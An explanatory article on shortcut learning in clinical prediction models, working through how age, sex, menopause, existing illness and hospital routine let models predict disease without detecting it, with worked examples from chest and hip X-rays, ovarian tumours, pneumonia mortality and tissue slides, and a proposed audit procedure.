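# Shortcut learning in clinical prediction models: age, sex, menopause and existing illness as stand-ins for disease

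## What a shortcut is, and the terms an audit needs

A clinical prediction model takes facts about a patient and returns the probability that the patient has a certain disease now or that a certain event will follow. Some models are short equations that use a handful of blood tests, and others are neural networks that process a whole X-ray. Any of them can have a fault that machine-learning researchers call shortcut learning, in which the model predicts the disease from something that tends to go with it, such as old age, and does little to detect the disease itself. Its measured accuracy may still be high because most patients fit the pattern, but its errors occur in the patients who don't.

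*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from chest radiology. A model trained to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, made an error on a patient whose age was unusual for the condition. Age may have influenced the prediction, because the patients with effusion in the training images were older on average than those without (51.3 years against 48.2), and the network encoded some information about age although it had not been given any. The error alone doesn't show this, since the image may simply have been hard to read.

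### From the X-ray to a decision

The *input* here is the image. The *label* is the recorded answer, effusion or no effusion, that the developers want the model to reproduce. During *training*, an algorithm passes through the images many times, adjusting the network's internal numbers until the output comes close to the labels. The output is a *score* between 0 and 1. A hospital sets a *threshold* and follows up every patient whose score is at or above it.

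Statisticians say "predictor" for input and "outcome" for label. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) give both sets of terms in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting standard for clinical prediction models. They also ask that no patient appear in both the training data and the evaluation data.

This procedure lets the algorithm use any pattern in the pixels that brings its scores closer to the labels, whether or not the pattern comes from the fluid. Age is often easy to detect because its signs appear throughout a chest X-ray.

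### Measures of accuracy

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through the example of ADNEX, a real model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data cover 894 women, 434 of them with cancer. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 had a benign tumour. Of the 316 it did not flag, 20 had cancer. The usual performance measures are calculated from these counts and from the model's risk scores.

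| Measure | Definition | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease whom the model flags | 414 of 434, or 95% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the disease whom the model leaves unflagged | 296 of 460, or 64% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the disease | 414 of 578, or 72% |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and what happens | Predictions added up to about 353 cancers; there were 434 |
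| AUC | Chance that a random patient with the disease scores above a random patient without it | 0.91, or 91 such pairs in 100 |

The threshold is a medical choice. A threshold of ten per cent means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one that a woman with cancer needs.

People often mistake sensitivity for positive predictive value. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a prostate test that is positive in about 86% of men with prostate cancer. Many people take this to mean that a man with a positive result almost certainly has cancer, but his actual chance of having it depends on how common the disease is. Nearly half the women in the ADNEX data had cancer. In a clinic where 5% do, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 48 correct alarms and 339 false ones per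 1,000 women, and the positive predictive value would drop from 72% to 12%. A change in case mix, the make-up of the patient population, can therefore ruin a model's usefulness even when the model has taken no shortcut.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. As Van Calster and colleagues note, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, though no woman would then reach the threshold. Any score that ranks patients better than chance also has an AUC above 0.5, whatever the score is based on. Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients with effusion are over 60, compared with 40% of those without. A rule that ignores the X-ray and scores everyone over 60 higher than the rest would have an AUC of 0.70 there.

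### Shortcuts, and three faults that resemble them

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, defined a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. They reached this definition by sorting rules according to the data they work on. Some rules work only on the training data. Shortcuts also work on new data from the same source, such as a randomly held-out part of the dataset, but fail when the data differ systematically. The intended rule continues to work on those data as well.

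Their demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, which showed that it had relied on location. Similarly, the over-60 rule keeps its AUC of 0.70 on any random sample from the invented hospital but falls to 0.5 on a ward where every patient is over 60. Geirhos and colleagues also cite a pneumonia model that did well at the hospitals it came from and surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognize which hospital each X-ray came from, partly from a metal token on the film, and used this to predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals.

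A random test split therefore cannot expose a shortcut, since, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, it usually contains the same misleading correlations as the training data. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, put the condition for a safe dataset in symbols. They divide an image into the features that the disease causes, *x_Z*, and the features that reveal an attribute such as age or sex, *x_A*. With *y* for the label, the data are unbiased if

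p(y | x_Z) = p(y | x_Z, x_A)

The equation means that once the disease features are known, the attribute features add nothing to the prediction. Where it fails, a model can reduce its error on those data by using *x_A*. Using it may be appropriate, since age raises the risk of many diseases. Somebody has to decide the intended rule in medicine, whereas everyone agrees on it in the stars and moons example.

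Papers in this field use terms loosely. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behavior" (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its handler's posture) and "confounders" as other names for shortcut learning. "Confounder" is a poor synonym, because it refers to a variable in the world rather than a rule inside a model. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) describes an X-ray classifier that exploits hospital identity as "overfitting", and lists dataset leakage among the causes of the Clever Hans effect. An auditor should distinguish shortcuts, confounders, overfitting and leakage because they have different remedies.

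Overfitting means that the model has fitted chance patterns in its training sample. It shows up when someone tests the model on new patients from the same hospital. More data of the same sort usually reduce overfitting, but they don't help with a shortcut, because the shortcut relies on a pattern that really exists in those patients.

*Label leakage unmasked* defines label leakage as the use of an input that contains information derived from the label or causally downstream of it. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed how much this can inflate a model's measured performance. They predicted death in hospital using only the billing codes for the same admission, and reached AUCs of 0.971 to 0.976 with three kinds of model. The most predictive codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Staff finalise billing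 codes only after discharge, so the prediction would come too late for a doctor to use. Of 92 published models that predicted events within one admission, 37 used these codes.

Leakage can be less obvious than that. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes sepsis datasets in which the records of patients with sepsis stop at its onset while everyone else's run to discharge, so a model can tell the groups apart by time since admission. For existing illness, leakage is hard to distinguish from fair use. The doctor knows about a diabetes code from last year's visit but may not know about the same code if it was written after discharge.

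Random errors are mistakes that follow no pattern, such as those caused by a blurred film or a mislabelled case. If a model misreads one patient of unusual age, either random error or a shortcut could be the cause. Better evidence of a shortcut would be many such errors, with false alarms more common among the old and missed cases more common among the young. Brown and colleagues caution that even this pattern could arise because the disease looks different in one group or the labels are worse for that group.

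### Confounders, mediators, colliders and proxies

How an auditor should interpret an attribute depends on its causal relation to the input and the label. Epidemiologists draw these relations as arrows from cause to effect. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, explain the main relations with examples from gum disease, and the same relations carry over fairly easily to chest X-rays.

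A confounder influences two things and so makes them correlated. Age, for example, affects both the image and the chance of an effusion (image ← age → effusion). Ageing changes how the spine, ribs and aorta look, and it also brings on the illnesses that cause effusion. The image and the diagnosis would therefore be correlated to some degree even if the fluid were invisible on the X-ray.

A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect, as heart failure does in age → heart failure → effusion. Existing illness is often a mediator. An analyst who compares only patients with equally healthy hearts removes part of the real effect of age on effusion, which may or may not suit the question being asked.

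A collider is a variable with two arrows running into it in a causal diagram. Bashir and colleagues draw poor plaque control → gum disease ← faulty immune response. If a patient has gum disease despite very clean teeth, a faulty immune response becomes the likely explanation. Selecting people by the collider, gum disease, links its two causes even if they are unrelated in the general population. Hospital datasets are routinely selected in this way, as in effusion → X-ray ordered ← old age. If doctors order X-rays more readily for older people, the young people in the dataset will be sicker than young people generally, and effusion will vary with age differently in the dataset than in the population.

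A proxy stands in for another variable and need not cause anything. Owning bookshelves, for example, predicts healthy gums if social position affects both (bookshelves ← social position → gum disease). Menopause and age are harder to separate. Their correlation is 0.71 in one dataset, in *Explainable AI reveals changes in skin microbiome composition linked to phenotypic differences*. *Routine Blood-Based Parameters Associated with Invasive Cervical Cancer* reports a model for distinguishing cervical cancer from its precursor, with patient groups that differed markedly in both age and menopausal status. Once the analysis included age, menopause had an odds ratio of 0.97, meaning almost no association of its own, so it had probably been standing in for age (age → menopause, age → cancer). For osteoporosis, the diagram would also need an arrow from menopause to the disease, because the loss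 of oestrogen at menopause itself raises the risk.

A proxy can predict a disease well. Bashir and colleagues remark that yellow fingertips point to gum disease, because smokers often have both. But the link between a proxy and the disease may be different in the next group of patients, which makes relying on the proxy risky.

### How an attribute gets into a model

An attribute such as age or sex can enter a model by an explicit route, as a table column that an auditor can see, change or delete. It can also enter by a hidden route, when an image, a signal or a piece of text contains enough clues to infer it, and deleting the column does not remove those clues.

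Chest X-rays carry a lot of information about age and sex. *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex* describes a network that, on X-rays of 47,060 healthy adults, estimated age with an average error of 2.1 years and told men from women almost perfectly. The spine, first ribs, aortic arch and heart contributed most to the age estimate. Because these people were healthy, the network cannot have inferred their age from disease. Jones and Glocker measured how much of this information several kinds of image carry. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms* covers recordings from 124,415 adults, and Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, analysed 1.3 million stained tissue slides.

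| Input | AUC for age | AUC for sex | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.92–0.93 | 0.98–0.99 | Jones and Glocker |
| Skin image | 0.80 | 0.72 | Jones and Glocker |
| Photograph of the retina | 0.81 | 0.64 | Jones and Glocker |
| Electrocardiogram | 0.92 | 0.95 | *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms* |
| Tissue slide, average over organs | 0.73 | 0.83 | Chen and colleagues |

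The age figures are only roughly comparable because Jones and Glocker split patients at 60, the electrocardiogram study split them at 40, and Chen and colleagues used six age bands. The averages also combine very different results. For sex, the slide results ranged from 0.97 in stomach tissue to 0.59 in the pancreas. Results depend on the patients as well as the input. In *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth*, the AUC for sex ranged from as low as 0.61 in younger children to 0.96 in teenagers and young adults.

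Clinical text can reveal a patient's menopausal status or racial group. Yin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal machine learning for menopause status prediction using LLM-extracted ultrasound features*, used a language model to search ultrasound reports for signs that the ovaries, the womb or its lining had shrunk. Those signs alone identified postmenopausal women with an AUC of 0.907. The women were all between 45 and 55, so age can explain only part of this result. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports that a simple word-frequency classifier could infer patients' racial group from machine-written clinical summaries better than chance, although the summaries seldom mentioned race. The likely clues were other illnesses, medications, social history and patterns of care.

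Encoding means that an attribute is present in a model's internal representation, so the model could use it. Reliance means that the attribute changes the output. Brown and colleagues found age weakly encoded in their effusion model. From the model's internal features, they could estimate a patient's age with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for guessing the mean age every time and 6.4 for a network built to predict age. This result does not show whether age affected any diagnosis, and Chen and colleagues make the same reservation about their slides.

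### The order of an audit

The steps of an audit depend on one another, and it is worth taking them in this order.

1. Decide with clinicians which attributes the model may use, and for what. Brown and colleagues would also consult patient groups. If this waits until the results are in, it becomes too easy to defend whatever the model turns out to do.
2. Examine the data for links between each attribute and the label, and check when staff recorded each item. A strong link is only an opportunity. Brown and colleagues detected shortcut learning for effusion, where the average ages differed by three years, and did not detect it in a skin model for acne, where they differed by more than 18.
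3. Compare the model with a demographics-only baseline, a simple model that has only age, sex and similar facts to go on. If the baseline comes close, the X-ray has added little.
4. Test the trained model for reliance, by changing the attribute or its encoding and watching the output.
5. Count the harm in patients at the threshold the hospital will actually use: false alarms, missed disease, and real abnormalities that would never have troubled anyone.
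6. Correct what needs correcting, run the tests again on the new model, and report both sets of results. The TRIPOD+AI checklist has 27 items for the report.

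## How models come to use age, sex and existing illness

A model can learn to rely on age when the input reveals the patient's age and age is associated with the label in the training data. X-rays, electrocardiograms and tissue slides all reveal age fairly well. The model's reliance on age then depends on how strongly age and disease are associated in the training data, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect.

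### The prior odds in the training data

The odds of a disease are the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it, so a risk of 80% means odds of 4. Take a patient with input *x* and attribute *a*, and let *y* be 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. Then

log [P(y=1 | x, a) / P(y=0 | x, a)] = log [p(x | y=1, a) / p(x | y=0, a)] + log [P(y=1 | a) / P(y=0 | a)]

The left side is the log odds of disease, which a well-trained model estimates. The likelihood ratio, p(x | y=1, a) / p(x | y=0, a), contains the disease signal. It compares how often this input occurs in people with and without the disease who share the attribute. The prior odds, P(y=1 | a) / P(y=0 | a), depend only on how common the disease is among people with that attribute. The algorithm learns the prior odds only from the training data, so any imbalance in those data affects the model's scores, even when the model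 is used at another hospital.

Suppose the training data hold 1,000 people.

| Age group | With the disease | Without it | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 400 | 100 | 4 |
| Under 60 | 100 | 400 | 1/4 |

Ranking these people by age group alone gives an AUC of 0.80. In a random pair of one person with the disease and one without, the sick person is in the older group and the healthy one in the younger group 64% of the time. Both are in the same group 32% of the time, and these ties count half. The prior odds of disease are 16 times as high in the older group. If a finding means the same at any age, the model therefore gives an older patient 16 times the odds of a younger patient with the same finding.

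Now suppose the finding is a shadow on the X-ray that appears in 60% of people with the disease and 20% of those without it, whatever their age. Seeing the shadow triples the odds of disease, and not seeing it halves them. The hospital installs the model in a clinic where half of each age group has the disease.

| Patient | Risk according to the model | True risk in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60, shadow | 92% | 75% |
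| Over 60, no shadow | 67% | 33% |
| Under 60, shadow | 43% | 75% |
| Under 60, no shadow | 11% | 33% |

At a threshold of 50%, the model flags every older patient and no younger one, so the X-ray makes no difference to who gets followed up. The model's AUC would be 0.86 on new patients from the original source, but 0.60 in the clinic if the two age groups there are equally large. Age alone would give 0.50 in the clinic, and the shadow alone would give 0.70 in both places. Fitting the training data as well as possible has therefore made the model less accurate in the clinic than a rule that ignores age.

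If the X-ray shows age clearly, *x* already determines *a*, and the score reflects the same prior odds even if nobody enters the patient's age. If the signs of age are faint, the score is an average of the risks for older and younger people, weighted by how old the patient appears to be.

Using the odds of disease learned for each group in the training data does not reduce a model's accuracy in a new population with the same imbalance between groups. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* about pneumonia, which is more common in older people nearly everywhere. An auditor therefore needs to know what caused an imbalance before predicting whether it will hold elsewhere.

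### Where the imbalance comes from

Researchers sometimes create it themselves. In a case-control study they collect people with the disease and people without it separately. If they include a share *s₁(a)* of the people with the disease in group *a*, and a share *s₀(a)* of those without, then

log prior odds in the data = log prior odds in the population + log [s₁(a) / s₀(a)]

Sampling every sick person and one healthy person in ten adds the same constant to the log-odds of disease at every age, which spoils calibration but creates no age shortcut. A shortcut arises when the fractions sampled vary with age, for instance because the cases come from a geriatric ward and the controls are hospital staff. Such sampling could produce the whole factor of 16 even if the disease were equally common at all ages. Matching each case with a control of the same age instead hides any real difference in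 risk between ages.

Referral also changes the prior odds of disease, because doctors choose whom to test. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues compared hip X-rays from emergency departments in Adelaide and New York. The fracture rate was 12% in Adelaide and 4% in New York. They suggest that American patients with chronic or mild complaints may go to an emergency department because they cannot afford care elsewhere. A model trained in either city would learn the local fracture rate, which depends partly on how patients come to be X-rayed.

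Diagnosis codes show which diseases were recorded, and recording can vary with age. Suppose 20% of both older and younger patients have a disease, but doctors code it in 90% of the older patients who have it and only 45% of the younger ones. The data then show rates of 18% and 9%, and a model trained on them gives older patients about 2.2 times the odds of disease that it gives younger patients. Testing the model at a second hospital with the same coding habits would not reveal the mistake. Some researchers therefore require more than a code. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* describes a pneumonia group in which every patient had to have a mention of the disease in their records, X-ray evidence, and at least one symptom or sign.

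Labels taken from written reports can also lead a model to rely on patient characteristics. Badgeley and colleagues used software to find mentions of fractures in radiologists' notes, and counted notes that mentioned none as negative. The radiologists knew the patient's history and often had several images, so a fracture might not be visible on every image labelled as having one. When the fracture isn't visible, the network can predict the label better only by learning which kinds of patients have fractures.

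### Pneumonia, asthma and the effect of treatment

Treatment can make a dangerous illness look protective. The best-known case began in the mid-1990s, when researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whose risk of death was low enough for them to be treated at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, and Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the same records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. The models predicted death in hospital from some 46 facts about each patient, including age, sex and whether the patient had asthma.

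The clinicians had asked for a death rate of about 1% among patients classed as low-risk, and the models did well by that measure. Ambrosino and colleagues used a program that writes if-then rules. In one version, they penalised it 30 times as heavily for classing a patient who died as low-risk as for the opposite error. Its rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of those 1,521 died, or about 1%.

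The rule learner also produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Neither of the 1990s papers mentions this rule. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports it; Rich Caruana had worked on the original project. According to the 2015 paper, the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If a hospital had sent these patients home because of their low death rate, they would have lost the intensive care that kept it low.

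In the formula, the prior odds for asthma are the odds of death under the care those patients received. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma died in intensive care and 20% would have died at home, while the death rate for everyone else was 11% in either place. In the records, asthma would then appear to cut the odds of death by more than half. But the decision about whom to send home depends on the odds of death at home, which asthma would double.

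Cooper and colleagues had explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, an assumption that fails here. They needed it because their database contained no outpatients. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have tested the assumption, but they considered it unethical.

The intensive-care explanation is plausible, though Caruana and colleagues give no admission figures to support it. Selection may also have contributed. If doctors admit people with asthma for milder pneumonia, those with asthma in an inpatient database will be less ill than the other patients, and hospital admission acts as a collider. Either way, the model is unsafe for deciding whom to admit.

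The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple equation with one weight for each input. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. The team could have fixed the asthma problem in the networks, for example by retraining them without the asthmatic patients, but would not have known what other errors remained. Caruana and colleagues imagine a network that has learned that pregnancy lowers risk, because pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive more aggressive care.

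Two decades later they fitted the same records with a model that adds up separate curves, one for each input and a few for pairs of inputs:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression, and a doctor could inspect every curve. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The curve for age rose from about −0.25 below age 50 to 0.35 above 85, which multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 1.8. A small jump at 86 may be noise, but Caruana and colleagues wonder whether doctors treat people over 85 differently, in which case the age curve would partly measure treatment.

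*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about this work, says that such patterns are not necessarily right or wrong. The low predicted risk for patients with asthma is correct for forecasting deaths among patients who will receive the usual care, but it becomes dangerous when it is used to decide who receives that care.

The project's next dataset partly addressed the problem. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used data from 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient died within 30 days, had a severe complication, or was admitted to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. Patients who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care now counted as high-risk,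 but those who were admitted as a precaution and did well still did not.

### Experiments on chest and hip X-rays

The pneumonia records listed asthma explicitly. By 2020 researchers were asking whether image networks also used patient attributes as shortcuts when nobody had supplied them. Jabbour and colleagues first trained networks to recognize such attributes from chest X-rays, using 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure and two large public collections. The AUC for sex was 0.96 in the patients with respiratory failure and rounded to 1.00 in the public collections. For age it was 0.72 in the patients with respiratory failure and 0.90 and 0.95 in the public collections. The networks could also predict whether a patient was insured through Medicaid, with an AUC of 0.70. Age alone predicted this equally well, so the network was probably estimating age from the bones and inferring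 insurance status from it.

They then deliberately created an extreme imbalance. In one training set, for example, every patient of one sex had heart failure and no patient of the other sex did. In the test set, sex and heart failure were unrelated. With a perfect match, the prior odds become infinite, so if a network can recognize sex, learning what heart failure looks like won't improve its predictions on the training set.

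| Task | AUC after balanced training | AUC after training with sex and disease matched |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, respiratory-failure patients | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Pneumonia, first public collection | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Pneumonia, second public collection | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Training on data that tied age, body mass index or race to the disease also lowered performance. Jabbour and colleagues introduce the problem with the example that clinical protocols might produce a dataset in which patients with pacemakers are unusually likely to have heart failure. Training on data with that link did no measurable harm, however, even though their network could recognize a pacemaker with an AUC of 0.97. Only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker and the test set held 111 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Real datasets are rarely as lopsided as these, so the drops in the table are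 closer to a worst case than to what an auditor should expect.

Badgeley and colleagues studied a naturally occurring imbalance. In 2019 they trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York health system, 572 of which were labelled as fractures. Using the image alone, a model predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.78. Adding patient data (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) raised the AUC to 0.86, and adding hospital process data, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, raised it to 0.91. The hospital process data alone gave an AUC of 0.89. A network could also predict all of these variables from the X-ray to some degree, and it identified the scanner model perfectly.

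To find out what the image model was using, they tested it on several groups of patients. In each successive group, the patients without fractures were more similar to those with fractures.

| How the patients without fractures were chosen | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, order priority and other hospital facts | 0.52 |

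Matching does not remove the fracture from anyone's X-ray, so a model that detected fractures would have stayed accurate, but this model's accuracy fell almost to chance. The shortcut depended mainly on symptoms and hospital routine. Age and sex explain very little of the drop, so an audit that balanced only those two would have missed the problem.

Badgeley and colleagues limited their model by shrinking each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which can erase a fine fracture line, and reducing it to ten numbers before making a prediction. They ran the same kind of test on another group's hip-fracture model, which was trained on twice as many images, most of them from a population with more fractures. That model also used a high-resolution close-up of the joint. Its AUC stayed at 0.99, though there were fewer variables to match. The prior odds add little when the disease signal is strong and the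 network can detect it.

Even a shortcut that holds up in the new population can mislead a doctor. A doctor who thinks the score reflects only the image will adjust it for the patient's age, and so count age twice. In the invented example above, a factor of 16 would become 256. Badgeley and colleagues simulated double counting by combining the image score with the patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. This loss is small, but double counting does more harm to the probabilities.

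### Race, and tissue from 25 organs

Race was hard to predict in the Michigan experiments, with an AUC of 0.66 in a small group of whom 9% were Black. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found much stronger evidence in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. According to Chen and colleagues, models in that study could predict self-reported race from several types of scan, including in patients from outside the original data, even where people could not see the relevant features. A radiologist looking at such an image cannot see that race is available to the model, and cannot cover up the part that reveals it.

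In November 2026 Chen and colleagues extended the search to routine tissue slides from 257,322 patients in one New York health system. They tested prediction of age and race in 25 organs, and of sex in the 19 organs where it was not too obvious, for a total of 69 combinations. The average AUC for race was 0.66, lower than for age or sex, and ranged from 0.53 in the pancreas to 0.79 in skin. Age was easiest to predict from breast tissue, with an AUC of 0.88.

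Different groups have different diseases, so a network might detect the disease and use it to predict the patient's age, race or sex. Chen and colleagues checked this by measuring AUC only among cases with similar diagnoses. The average fell by 0.022 for age, 0.012 for race and 0.010 for sex. Giving each demographic group equal weight in training made a similarly small difference. Most of the information therefore seems to come from something other than the broad diagnosis. In the breast it may be the gland tissue, which shrinks with age, and in skin it may be pigment. But doctors also take biopsies for different reasons in different groups, and the diagnosis categories were too coarse to rule this out as a source.

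The breast slides also have an uneven spread of ages across diagnoses, which makes a shortcut possible. Patients aged 20 to 34 accounted for 30% of the cases grouped under fibroadenoma, a benign lump, but 10% of all breast cases. Those aged 75 and over accounted for 24% of the invasive cancers but 12.5% of all breast cases. A network trained on these slides to tell cancer from fibroadenoma could lower its error by estimating the patient's age.

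## Deciding when an attribute is a legitimate predictor

A network that used age to tell breast cancer from fibroadenoma would be relying on a real link, since a pathologist also expects cancer more readily in a patient of 80. Brown and colleagues list similar links: hereditary hair loss is more common in men, breast cancer in women, and melanoma in people with lighter skin. A model may perform worse if it ignores such links, but if it relies on them too heavily it will fail the patients who don't fit, such as a man with breast cancer or a dark-skinned person with melanoma. Before seeing any test results, an auditor has to decide how much reliance on an attribute is acceptable.

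### What to ask of each attribute

An attribute's legitimacy as a predictor depends first on whether its link to the disease holds where the hospital will use the model. The link between age and pneumonia probably does, but a link that researchers created by taking their cases from a geriatric ward does not. Links with existing illness can be especially fragile, because they depend on which conditions local doctors look for and record.

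It also matters whether the model is meant to detect a disease that is present or to estimate a risk. When a tool reports fluid on a chest X-ray, the doctor will assume that something in the image supports the report, so a score that is high mainly because the patient is old will mislead the doctor. But leaving age out of a tool that estimates the chance of a hip fracture over the next ten years would only make the estimate worse.

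Whether age is a legitimate predictor can depend on how doctors diagnose the disease. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes doctors who diagnose osteoporosis from CT scans and use the patient's age to help distinguish it from similar diseases. Two patients of different ages can therefore have the same scan but receive different diagnoses. A model trained on those diagnoses will probably learn to use age, which may be desirable as long as the hospitals that adopt the model diagnose in the same way.

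Whether an attribute belongs in the model also depends on whether it is counted elsewhere in the decision. If the model already includes age, a doctor who adjusts the score for age using their own judgment may count it twice, as described earlier, and so may a hospital that sets a lower threshold for older patients. Age can also be left out altogether if the developers leave it to the doctor and the doctor assumes the model has accounted for it.

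The last test is whether using the attribute leads to the right action. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data passes every other test here, but following it would have sent the wrong patients home. For any existing illness, an auditor should ask what will happen to a patient whose score changes because of that illness alone, and should be most suspicious when the illness lowers the score.

### Should a model use everything that predicts?

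Jones and Glocker supply the best argument for letting a model use anything that predicts, although they don't recommend it in every case. They analyse methods that strip an attribute out of a network's internal representation. They call such a method effective if it removes something that an ordinary model would have encoded, and harmless if what remains predicts the label as well as the full image does. With unlimited data, an ordinary model encodes the attribute only if it helps to predict the label once the disease features are known. In the notation used earlier, an effective removal therefore requires

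p(y | x_Z, x_A) ≠ p(y | x_Z) in the training population,

and a harmless one requires

p(y | x_Z, x_A) = p(y | x_Z) in the population where the model is tested.

Methods that withhold information from a model can only hurt its predictions, unless the information's predictive value is spurious and will disappear when the model goes into use. That can happen only if the population the model is used on differs from the one it was trained on. This would explain why earlier studies, which tested such methods on held-out data from the same source, found no consistent improvement over ordinary training.

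The argument is sound, but it concerns accuracy in predicting the label, and the labels may be wrong for one group. Jones and Glocker tested the effect of such errors in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. In each, they relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained models on those labels, and tested them on correct ones. Where a classifier's AUC for identifying the group was below 0.9, the mislabelling did no statistically significant damage, because the model applied what it had learned from the other group. As the group became easier to identify, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further. A model that uses every available predictor will learn to under-diagnose a group whose sick patients are often labelled healthy, and its test results will look fine if the test labels have the same fault.

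Other researchers would let a model use an attribute only if its link to the label has an acceptable cause. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) argued in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that causal reasoning makes choices about data collection and labelling easier to scrutinise. Jones and colleagues use causal diagrams to distinguish three ways a patient attribute can become linked to a label, and give an acceptable and an unacceptable example of each.

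| What differs between groups | A link to keep | A link to remove |
|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | Older people have a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease, in a model that reads brain scans | Racial groups have unequal access to skin clinics, which distorts how common a disease appears in each |
| How the disease looks | Breast density affects how cancer appears in men and women | One region refers patients for ultrasound at a later stage of the disease than another |
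| How people or software label it | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software labels X-rays from written reports and handles English better than Spanish |

The two examples in each row can produce identical data, so no statistical test on the dataset will tell them apart, and someone has to know how the hospital works. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) makes the same point about sex and chest X-rays. A dataset might contain more men than women with a disease because of physiology or because of past inequalities in care, and an expert in the field would have to examine the cause. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference will persist when the model is in use, whether a known biological mechanism explains it, and whether a medical ethicist would accept the use of the attribute. If the answers favour keeping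 the link, ordinary training is probably appropriate. For example, an Alzheimer's model would perform worse if it were forced to ignore age.

I find two difficulties with this approach in practice.

 

An attribute is often linked to the label by several paths, as when older people have more heart failure and doctors also X-ray them more readily. Jones and colleagues know of no image-analysis method that can keep the acceptable path while removing the other. Their test is also based on an imagined hospital without bias. Unequal access to skin clinics may well persist at a real hospital, and a model that corrects for it could be less accurate there. Someone still has to make the ethical choice that the diagram shows.

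A third approach is to supply the attribute as an input instead of leaving the model to infer it. Jones and colleagues recommend this where age matters and is hard to determine from the image. A recorded age is more accurate than an estimate from the ribs, and in a simple equation anyone can read its weight and change it. A neural network given an age column, though, can still infer age from the image, so the column's weight may understate age's total effect. Developers can reduce this problem by training the image model on data in which the disease is equally common at every age, then adding the prior odds for each age group separately. A hospital can then replace those odds with its own. In the invented clinic described earlier, this would give every patient the correct risk.

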